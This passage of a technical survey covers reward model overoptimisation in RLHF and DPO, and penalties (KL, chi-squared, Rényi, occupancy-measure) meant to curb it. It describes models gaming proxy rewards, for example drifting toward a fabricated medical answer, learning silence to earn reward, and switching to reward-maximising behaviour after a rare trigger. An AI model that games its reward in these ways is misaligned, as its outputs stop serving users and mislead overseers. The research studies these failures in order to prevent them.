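where the covariance is under the policy at that λ. At λ = 0 that policy is the reference policy, which yields a simple test. A slight loosening of the tie raises true reward if the true and proxy rewards have a positive covariance under the reference policy, and lowers it if the covariance is negative.

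In the example, the covariance between the proxy and true quality is 0.23 under the reference policy, and the correlation is 0.95. As β falls, the covariance shrinks, reaches zero where true quality peaks, and is −0.44 at β = 0.5. The proxy was an excellent guide to the reference policy's answers, and it has not changed, but it is a bad guide to the answers the trained model now gives.

If the reference policy instead gave the fabricated answer 10% of the time and the sound one 30%, the covariance would be −0.36, and any training on this proxy, however gentle, would at first make the model worse. The covariance changes sign when the fabricated answer's share is about 3.8%.

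A developer can run this test before training, by drawing answers from the reference policy and scoring them with both the proxy and some trusted measure of quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues extend it from the first step to the whole curve:

E_β[true] − E_ref[true] = Cov_ref( true, exp(proxy/β) / E_ref[exp(proxy/β)] ).

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the reference policy. In experiments on summarisation and safety, estimates of the gain in the reward being optimised usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. They settled more slowly at small β, where a few high-scoring answers dominate the average.

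That weakness matters because the fall happens at small β. A developer who draws 100 answers in the example has a 90% chance of never seeing the fabricated one. The proxy then looks perfect, and the estimated curve never turns down. With 1,000 draws, the chance of missing it is still 37%. The test is therefore much better at showing whether to loosen the tie at all than at showing where to stop.

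With many prompts and a single β, the slope is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A reward model could correlate well with quality across prompts just by giving low scores to all answers to hard questions, yet be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

### The founding experiment

Measuring the rise and fall in true quality takes a very large number of quality judgements, which would be expensive to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead. Their "gold" standard, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 comparisons. They held back 10% of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either with PPO or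 by best-of-n, and tracked the gold reward.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and measure gold reward as a gain over the reference. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d).

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. The original paper calls these coefficients α and β, but they are unrelated to the regularisation strength.

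For best-of-n, the derivative is zero at the peak, where d = a/2b, KL = a²/4b² and the gain is a²/4b. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or the best of about 1,400 answers. If b is 0.4 instead, the peak is at 1.56 nats, or the best of about 12. Doubling b halves the peak gain but cuts the best n by a factor of more than 100, so a developer who reused the n chosen for the better reward model would go far past the peak.

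For reinforcement learning, the peak is at KL = exp(2a/b − 2), which is even more sensitive to a and b. With a = 1, raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from 20 nats to 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the starting point, which cannot be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

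The value of b fell smoothly as proxies got larger. In reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for every proxy, so a larger proxy helped mainly by delaying the fall. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. More preference data did help, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later estimated that the best KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

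These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much messier. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

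### Noise is not enough to cause the fall

True reward can keep rising as the tie is loosened even when the proxy is inaccurate. Suppose the error is pure noise, independent of the true reward under the reference policy. The factor exp(error/β) then boosts good and bad answers alike, so error and true reward remain independent under the tilted policy. The covariance of true and proxy reward therefore equals the variance of the true reward, which is never negative. True reward keeps rising unless the noise is so extreme that exp(error/β) has an infinite mean under the reference policy for every β.

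Gao and colleagues prove a related result for selection by score. If the true reward is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or very small, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(noise) )

points of true reward. The developer gets less than the proxy promised but still comes out ahead.

True reward falls only if the answers that the proxy overrates tend to be bad. Gao and colleagues think this happens when training pushes the model towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better because that was true at every length it saw. They attribute the coefficient b mostly to such errors, and the amount by which a falls below the proxy's own slope to noise. They did not test this separately, but it fits the finding that b shrinks as reward models get larger.

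### What the penalty did

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty's weight, β, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger β made the run settle sooner, but on the same curve of gold reward against divergence that an unpenalised run followed. They compare the effect to early stopping. The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened.

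If this holds generally, β determines where on the curve a run ends up but does not raise the curve. Only a better reward model or a different kind of restraint could do that. The tilted-policy theory also suggests this, since each value of β corresponds to one point on a single path. A penalised run has a practical advantage, because it settles near its final divergence and does not have to be stopped at the right moment. But choosing β, like choosing when to stop, requires knowing where true reward peaks.

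Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Even in the runs without a penalty, PPO's clipping slowed the drift from the reference policy, and they could not explain why clipping seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit on divergence that suits one method does not suit the other. Similarly, in tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each divergence, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt) fell well short.

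The three-answer example also shows that two methods can do different amounts of damage at the same divergence. Best-of-n does best at n = 10, with a true reward of 0.96 at 0.88 nats, while the tilted policy has already dropped to 0.54 at 0.73 nats. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it behaves the same whether the proxy gives the fabricated answer 3 or 1.01, whereas the tilted policy gives that answer more probability the more the proxy overestimates it.

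The experiment's main limitation is that it measures how far a proxy departs from another reward model, the gold model, so it cannot detect errors that the two share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their set-up leaves out another source of overoptimisation, the gap between labels and what people intend.

### The same hump without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs and seven values of β. They compared DPO with two variants. IPO pushes the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer towards a fixed target, and SLiC stops pushing once the gap is large enough.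 GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the data set.

Win rates rose and then fell as β decreased under all three methods. At lower β, most runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. The largest model declined less, and showed little or no decline with IPO. Each win rate is based on 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip in one run is weak evidence of a decline. The repetition of the pattern across methods and model sizes is stronger evidence.

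Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the first. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they aren't enough to determine its exact formula.

DPO doesn't use a reward model to score unfamiliar answers, so the explanation has to differ from the one for RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues point to the loss, which constrains only differences between answers in the data and so leaves much of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers. The reference policy gives the first two equally often, and the data contain two comparisons between them, with each preferred once. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them equal,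 near-zero probabilities and puts the rest on the third answer, which nobody compared. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs predicted the win rate.

One of their results counts against very tight ties. When the KL budget was small, answer length explained more of the change that training had made to the model's probabilities. They suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the preferences first. If so, a large β reduces how much the model learns and also shifts what it learns towards crude features such as length.

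Online DPO deals with the missing coverage by repeatedly drawing new pairs from the current model and having a judge model label them, but true quality still rises and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models this way with β = 0.02. Their true reward was a 32-billion-parameter evaluator trained on Reddit votes, with its outputs expressed as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. With one trained judge, the writing model reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460.

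That judge had agreed with the evaluator on 83% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. The untrained version had agreed on only 60%, yet the model trained with the untrained version was ahead at step 460, at 542. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories is some evidence about the covariance at the start of training, but much weaker evidence about the covariance under the model that training produces.

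### Curves with other shapes

Rising and then falling is only one of four regimes that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They order the reference policy's answers by proxy score and look at how true reward changes at the lowest and highest ends.

| True reward at the low end | True reward at the high end | Effect of stronger selection on true reward |
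|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Keeps improving |
| Rising | Falling | Improves, then declines (hacking) |
| Falling | Rising | Declines, then improves ("grokking") |
| Falling | Falling | Declines from the start |

The classification is useful, but the ends of the line do not determine whether true quality rises before it falls. In the version of the example where the fabricated answer has a reference probability of 10%, true reward still rises and then falls along the ranking, from 0 to 1 to −2. But picking the higher-ranked of just two answers lowers the average true reward from 0.10 to 0.07. The covariance test identifies this case.

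Khalaf and colleagues also state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. The claim requires a further condition, that true reward itself turns at most once along the ranking. If we add to the original example a fourth answer with a reference probability of one in a million, a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 4, true reward climbs to 0.65, falls to about −1.5 at β = 0.25, and rises again to 0.87 at β = 0.1. True reward followed much the same pattern for the question about the sponge and the pothole.

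Their method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers from the reference policy with both proxy and true scores. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns an answer at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true reward stops changing with n where

∫ true(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. In the three-answer example the solution is n = 10. For soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/β), the corresponding condition is zero covariance between true reward and percentile. The equation also holds at a minimum, and can have several solutions when the ranking has several turns, so it is worth plotting the whole curve before trusting a solution.

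In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top-scoring 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on labels from a larger reward model, corrupting a quarter of the labels for some proxies. Tuning recovered the peak in true reward when hacking appeared, but when the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was the reference policy itself.

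HedgeTune still needs a trusted measure of quality. Khalaf and colleagues describe it as a one-time calibration, for which a developer might use a reward model too expensive to run all the time. Like the covariance test, it cannot account for errors in answers that the sample does not contain.

Wahi uses an example with five possible answers to show how much depends on where the proxy's error lies. The reference policy has a true reward of 0.31, and Wahi considers two proxies. Proxy A overrates two poor answers that the reference policy gives 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. Proxy B overrates a worthless answer that the reference policy gives half the time.

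With proxy A, true reward under the tilted policy follows the familiar pattern, rising to 0.67 and then falling to 0.40 at β = 0.05. With proxy B, true reward declines from the start. The covariance test distinguishes the two proxies, giving 0.10 for A and −0.03 for B.

Wahi also tried an optimiser that could shift the probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount, as a stand-in for prompt editing. The restriction worked well under proxy A, where true reward ended at 0.60. Under proxy B, true reward ended at 0.04 because the optimiser could still easily reach the damaging answer.

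A KL budget has the same weakness. Under proxy A, always giving the top-scoring answer requires a KL divergence of log 200, or 5.3 nats, so a budget of 1 nat prevents it. Under proxy B, the model can give the worthless answer every time, and lose all of its true reward, with a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the same budget would never constrain it.

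## Why the measure of distance matters as much as its strength

The tilted policy is optimal only when distance from the reference policy is measured by KL divergence. Changing β moves the model along the resulting curve of true reward, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments a KL penalty did not raise that curve. Using a different measure of distance changes the curve itself, sometimes greatly.

### How a small KL divergence can hide a large change

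Suppose training moves 1% of a model's probability onto an answer to which the reference policy gives a probability of e^−20, about two in a billion. The answer is now nearly five million times as likely as before. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01 / e^−20) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.14 nats.

The tilted policy in the medical example had the same divergence at β = 1, where its main change was to replace evasive answers with sound ones.

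The number is small because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1, with y drawn from π.

For the same change, it comes to about 48,500. The table shows both measures when training moves 1% of the probability onto answers of different rarity.

| Reference probability of the answer | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
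|---|---|---|
| e^−10 (1 in 22,000) | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| e^−20 (1 in 485 million) | 0.14 | 48,500 |
| e^−40 (1 in 235 quadrillion) | 0.34 | 24 trillion |

If two answers each come to make up 1% of replies, and one was 485 million times rarer than the other under the reference policy, the rarer one adds only 0.2 nats more to the KL divergence. Whether that is acceptable depends on the answer. A clumsy phrase in 1% of replies does little harm, but a fatal dose in 1% of medical replies would be a disaster, and the KL divergence could be the same for both.

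### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the proxy reward a model can gain within a small KL budget depends on how fast the probability of very high scores falls under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, as under a power law, and light-tailed otherwise, as with the normal distribution.

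The proof takes a high threshold t and scales up the probability of all answers scoring above t until they have a combined probability of c/t. Each of them scores more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by about c or more. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · log( 1 / P(score > t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold brings the penalty towards zero while the gain stays at least c.

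Suppose we want to raise the average proxy reward by 10. If the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, the increase takes 0.15 nats with a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0003 nats with a threshold of a million. If the probability is e^−t, a light tail, the increase takes about 10 nats at any high threshold.

This extra proxy reward may not reflect any gain in true reward. If true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy allows only a tiny change in it. So when errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence, yet are no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find one.

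When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, loosening the tie to the reference policy keeps raising the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero.

Independence is a demanding condition, and it is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has normal errors with a variance of 4 for answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to middling answers with lucky errors. As a developer selects for ever higher scores, the average true reward approaches 1 and stops there. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the luckiest answers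 come from the top of the middling range.)

They then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

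Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average proxy reward by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, but it found no sign of a heavy tail.

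If reward models generally have light tails, heavy-tailed error does not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is instead dependence between error and quality. They also conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL, and order 2 is log(1 + χ²). They prove that for any order above 1, a fixed divergence budget limits the gain in proxy reward even under a broad class of heavy tails. At order 2, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by how far its score exceeds a threshold, and drops answers that score below it. Above the threshold, the multiplier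 grows linearly with the score, whereas under KL it grows exponentially.

Ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, so Zhang and colleagues made a heavy-tailed one by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores and judged it with a stronger reward model. True reward rose and then collapsed under KL, but it mostly rose and levelled off under orders 2 to 10.

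However, they kept β at 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. Raising the order therefore also tied the model more tightly to its reference policy, which may account for some of the stability. The theorem also caps only the inflation of the proxy reward, but does not guarantee any true reward.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built a chi-squared penalty into DPO. The usual DPO loss compares the logarithms of two probability ratios. Theirs, which they call χPO, applies a different function φ to each ratio:

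loss = −log σ( β · [ φ( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − φ( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) ] ), where φ(z) = z + log z.

The method also clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range. The z comes from a chi-squared penalty and the log z from a KL penalty. The KL penalty is needed because DPO recovers the reward from the policy's probabilities, and a chi-squared penalty alone can drive some of those to zero, which makes recovery impossible.

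With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the limit is 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 with the KL penalty and about 11 with the mixed penalty, ignoring the constant.

The difference is large in the medical example, where the reference policy gives the fabricated answer 0.1% of the time and the proxy badly overrates it.

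| β | Fabricated, KL | True reward, KL | Fabricated, mixed | True reward, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.61 | 0.3% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 0.54 | 0.5% | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 87.9% | −1.64 | 0.9% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | −2.00 | 2.0% | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | −2.00 | 19.7% | 0.41 |

At β = 1 the mixed penalty is more restrictive than KL, and the model learns less. But the best true reward under the mixed penalty is about 0.94, compared with 0.65 under KL, and the reward stays above 0.8 over a wide range of β. Overoptimisation still sets in eventually. Like a KL budget, the mixed penalty gives little protection against a bad answer that is already common. If the reference policy gave that answer half the time, chi-squared would not exceed 1 even if the model always gave it.

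The theoretical case for chi-squared rests on how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to new answers. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, ignoring the complication that only differences in reward matter. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on another policy's answers is at most

ε · √( 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref) ).

If the reward model overrates the e^−20 answer by 1,000 and is otherwise perfect, its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is a negligible 0.045. Under the new policy, which gives that answer 1% of the time, the average error is 10, as the formula predicts. The KL divergence is 0.14 nats, which doesn't indicate an error this large.

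Huang and colleagues use this inequality to prove a guarantee for χPO. Choose any policy to compare with, and let C be 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the reference. Up to constants, the trained model's true reward falls short of that policy's by at most

ε · √C + β · C + ε² / β.

The second term is the loss from tying the model too tightly to the reference policy, and the third is the loss from tying it too loosely. They balance at β = ε/√C. As the number of preference pairs grows, the reward estimates become more accurate, so ε shrinks and the best β shrinks with it.

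The guarantee needs the data to cover only one good policy. If the reference policy gives that policy's answers reasonably often, C is small and the trained model will do nearly as well as the good policy. With KL alone, comparable guarantees require good coverage of every policy that training might reach. The tilted policy can multiply a rare answer's probability so much that the reward model's error on that answer matters, and the KL penalty is too weak to cancel the error.

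Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four answers and n preference pairs. A safe answer is worth ½, and the reference policy gives it half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2n). The fourth answer is worth 0 and has the remaining probability. The data may well contain neither rare answer, and the fitted reward can then be higher for the rare answer worth 0. When this happens with n = 1,000, a model trained with the KL penalty scores on average about 0.03 less than one that always gives the safe answer, even with the best β. The mixed penalty can reduce this shortfall to about 0.003.

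The guarantee's constants grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on C, which a developer does not know. The guarantee also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences do not reduce to a single score per answer, no method can offer a guarantee based on covering one good policy.

They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o as the judge. Each figure is an average over three runs.

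| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard settings, β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods are within each other's margin of error. χPO does better when the penalty is too weak or training goes on too long. Part of this advantage may come from the strength of the penalty rather than the measure of distance, since χPO's mixed penalty is stronger at the same β and its models ended up with a much lower KL divergence. χPO also did worse after four passes at β = 0.05.

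### Penalising the states a policy visits

A chatbot that answers one question makes one decision, if we count the whole answer as a single action. A system that acts repeatedly can drift far from its reference policy through small changes at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In any given situation, the trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy would. But over time the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, which would rarely happen under the reference policy.

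Their remedy is to compare the distributions of situations and actions that the two policies encounter over time, known as occupancy measures, and to penalise the chi-squared divergence between them. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and each gain is in standard deviations under that policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ).

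Training then maximises proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The formula also suggests setting that multiple to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so the penalty weakens as the proxy improves.

The bound works well for the medical example, where the correlation r is 0.95. At β = 0.5 it guarantees a gain of 0.143 in true reward over the reference policy, and the actual gain is 0.145. At β = 0.25, where chi-squared is about 770, it guarantees nothing, and the policy is worse than the reference. But a developer has to estimate r from a sample, and a sample that misses the fabricated answer gives a correlation of 1 and a penalty of zero.

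Liu and colleagues consider the original method's worst-case guarantee weak and derive a stricter objective. When proxy rewards are scaled to unit variance, their penalty's weight is √(1 − r²)/r. At a correlation of r = 0.3, this is about 3.2, compared with 0.95 in the original method.

The states that two policies visit are harder to compare than their word probabilities, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and use its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

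| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

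For glucose, nearly all of the improvement comes from penalising states instead of actions, and the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly matters. The choice of divergence matters more in the gridworld, a toy task in which a robot waters tomatoes. In RLHF on single answers, penalising states is equivalent to penalising actions, so only the divergence can make a difference. Chi-squared beat KL there by 0.13, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between states and actions to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

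### Forward and reverse KL

A developer also has to choose the direction of the KL divergence. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes that most practical systems penalise reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref). Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is large when the trained model has stopped giving answers that the reference policy gives often.

Forward KL guards against lost variety better than reverse KL, but it does little about rare new behaviour. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and the trained model gives the first 99.9% of the time. Reverse KL is then close to its maximum of 0.69 nats, while forward KL is 2.76 nats and grows without limit as the second answer disappears. However, forward KL penalises the answer with reference probability e^−20 less than reverse KL does. When the trained model gives that answer 1% of the time, forward KL is only 0.01 nats.

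In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions in a model learning to solve mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems was about to fall, then continued from that checkpoint with a reverse KL penalty, using the checkpoint as the reference policy. They tried values of β from 0.001 to 1.0 and scored 32 answers per problem.

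With β at 0.1 or below, the penalty only delayed the fall. At 1.0, the model was stable but stopped improving. Raising β reduced reverse KL drastically, but forward KL fell much more slowly. The paper infers that the model was concentrating on a few of the reference policy's solution methods and abandoning the others, a shift that reverse KL penalises only lightly.

The model in this experiment was overfitting to its training problems. A program checked the answers, so a faulty reward model was not the cause. The result is therefore evidence about how well reverse KL preserves variety, and only indirectly about reward hacking. The proposed remedy drops the KL penalty and adds a correct answer from the reference policy to every group of training answers. Together with a change to the training objective, this prevented the fall and let the model keep improving.

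### Staying close to an imitator

All these measures compare the trained model with the reference policy, which is an imperfect imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator does not ensure staying close to the person it imitates, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. If a person never does something and the imitator does it one time in a million, the person's divergence from the imitator is tiny. A model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

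In a situation unlike any in its data, a good imitator cannot reliably predict what the person it imitates would do, so it should give some probability to many actions that the person would never take. A model trained to maximise reward can then learn to choose those actions.

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and favours simple ones. One such pattern is to behave like the person being imitated until some unprecedented event, then maximise reward. If a short program can describe the switch, the imitator gives the pattern a non-negligible probability. No earlier data count against it, because the event has never happened. A model can therefore adopt the pattern and add only a fixed amount to the KL divergence, set by the length of the program, however long it goes on acting that way. More training data helps only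 very slowly, as the simplest possible trigger events occur and stop being unprecedented.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. The trained model played a teacher, and the untrained one played a student and also served as the reference policy. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They first tried a fixed β but could not find a good value, because either the model found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They switched to a hard KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

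With 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, even the reference policy was likely to stay silent. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat one 85% of the time and to the 20-nat one 89% of the time.

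A budget of 10 nats is no looser than the one Ziegler's team allowed for cheerful text. It lets a model always show behaviour that the reference policy shows once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one of 22,000 real conversations. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence rather than the average per token.

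The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not the theory's idealised imitator, and silence is a simple habit rather than a sophisticated plan for maximising reward. There were also few runs, three with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which the researchers discarded because the model had learned too little.

Chi-squared would penalise the switch to silence far more heavily, since the penalty for committing fully to a one-in-22,000 behaviour is about 22,000, compared with 10 under KL. It would still measure distance from the imitator. Total variation would be worse than KL because it adds up changes in probability without regard to rarity, so a 1% shift carries the same penalty whether the answer was common or impossible. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under a total variation limit shifts as much probability as the limit allows to the reward-maximising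 action, even if the reference policy is the trusted person.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy instead. Their cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask for help. With high probability, a model within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, so they could not test it.

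### The case for keeping KL

KL has a strong practical advantage because training can estimate it with little extra compute, by averaging log-ratios it already calculates. Estimating chi-squared from samples requires averaging the ratios themselves, so a single answer with a log-ratio of 20 counts as much as about 22,000 answers with a log-ratio of 10. The estimate can vary greatly depending on whether the sample includes one such answer.

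KL also works well when the errors are mild and the strength is right. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to work well for language models in practice, and their own RLHF results show only a small benefit from chi-squared when each penalty is at its best strength. The summarisation results for χPO show the same pattern. For single answers, the main evidence for chi-squared is that performance suffers less when a developer sets β too low, which is useful because nobody knows the right β in advance.

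A developer worried about extreme errors can also keep KL and limit the reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. In the medical example, capping the proxy reward at 1 gives the fabricated answer the same score as the sound one. The fabricated answer stays rare however small β is, and true reward rises to 0.99 as β falls to zero. The cap works there because no answer is truly worth more than 1. If large rewards or losses are real, a cap introduces its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss if it were scored like a moderate one.

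## Being cautious about the reward instead of about distance

A cap lowers every very high score, including accurate ones. A more selective method lowers the reward only where the reward model is likely to be wrong. The KL penalty, which ties the model to its reference policy, instead depends only on how much more likely training has made an answer, so it is the same whether the answer's score is reliable or badly inflated.

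Being cautious about the reward can amount to being cautious about distance from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues derived their chi-squared penalty by guarding against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. A single correlation doesn't identify which answers the proxy overrates, so the method has to treat as suspect every answer that the reference policy rarely gives. Improving on a distance penalty requires some evidence of where the proxy's errors are.

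### Discounting the fabricated answer

Disagreement between reward models is one kind of evidence. Suppose a developer trains five of them and scores the three answers to the medical question. All five give the evasive answer 0 and the sound answer 1. The fabricated answer is unlike their training data, and they give it 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0. The average is 3, the score in the original example. The variance is 5.2, and subtracting half of it lowers the score to 0.4. The table shows the tilted policy's true reward with no discount, a mild discount to 2, and the full discount to 0.4.

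| β | Fabricated scored 3 | Fabricated scored 2 | Fabricated scored 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
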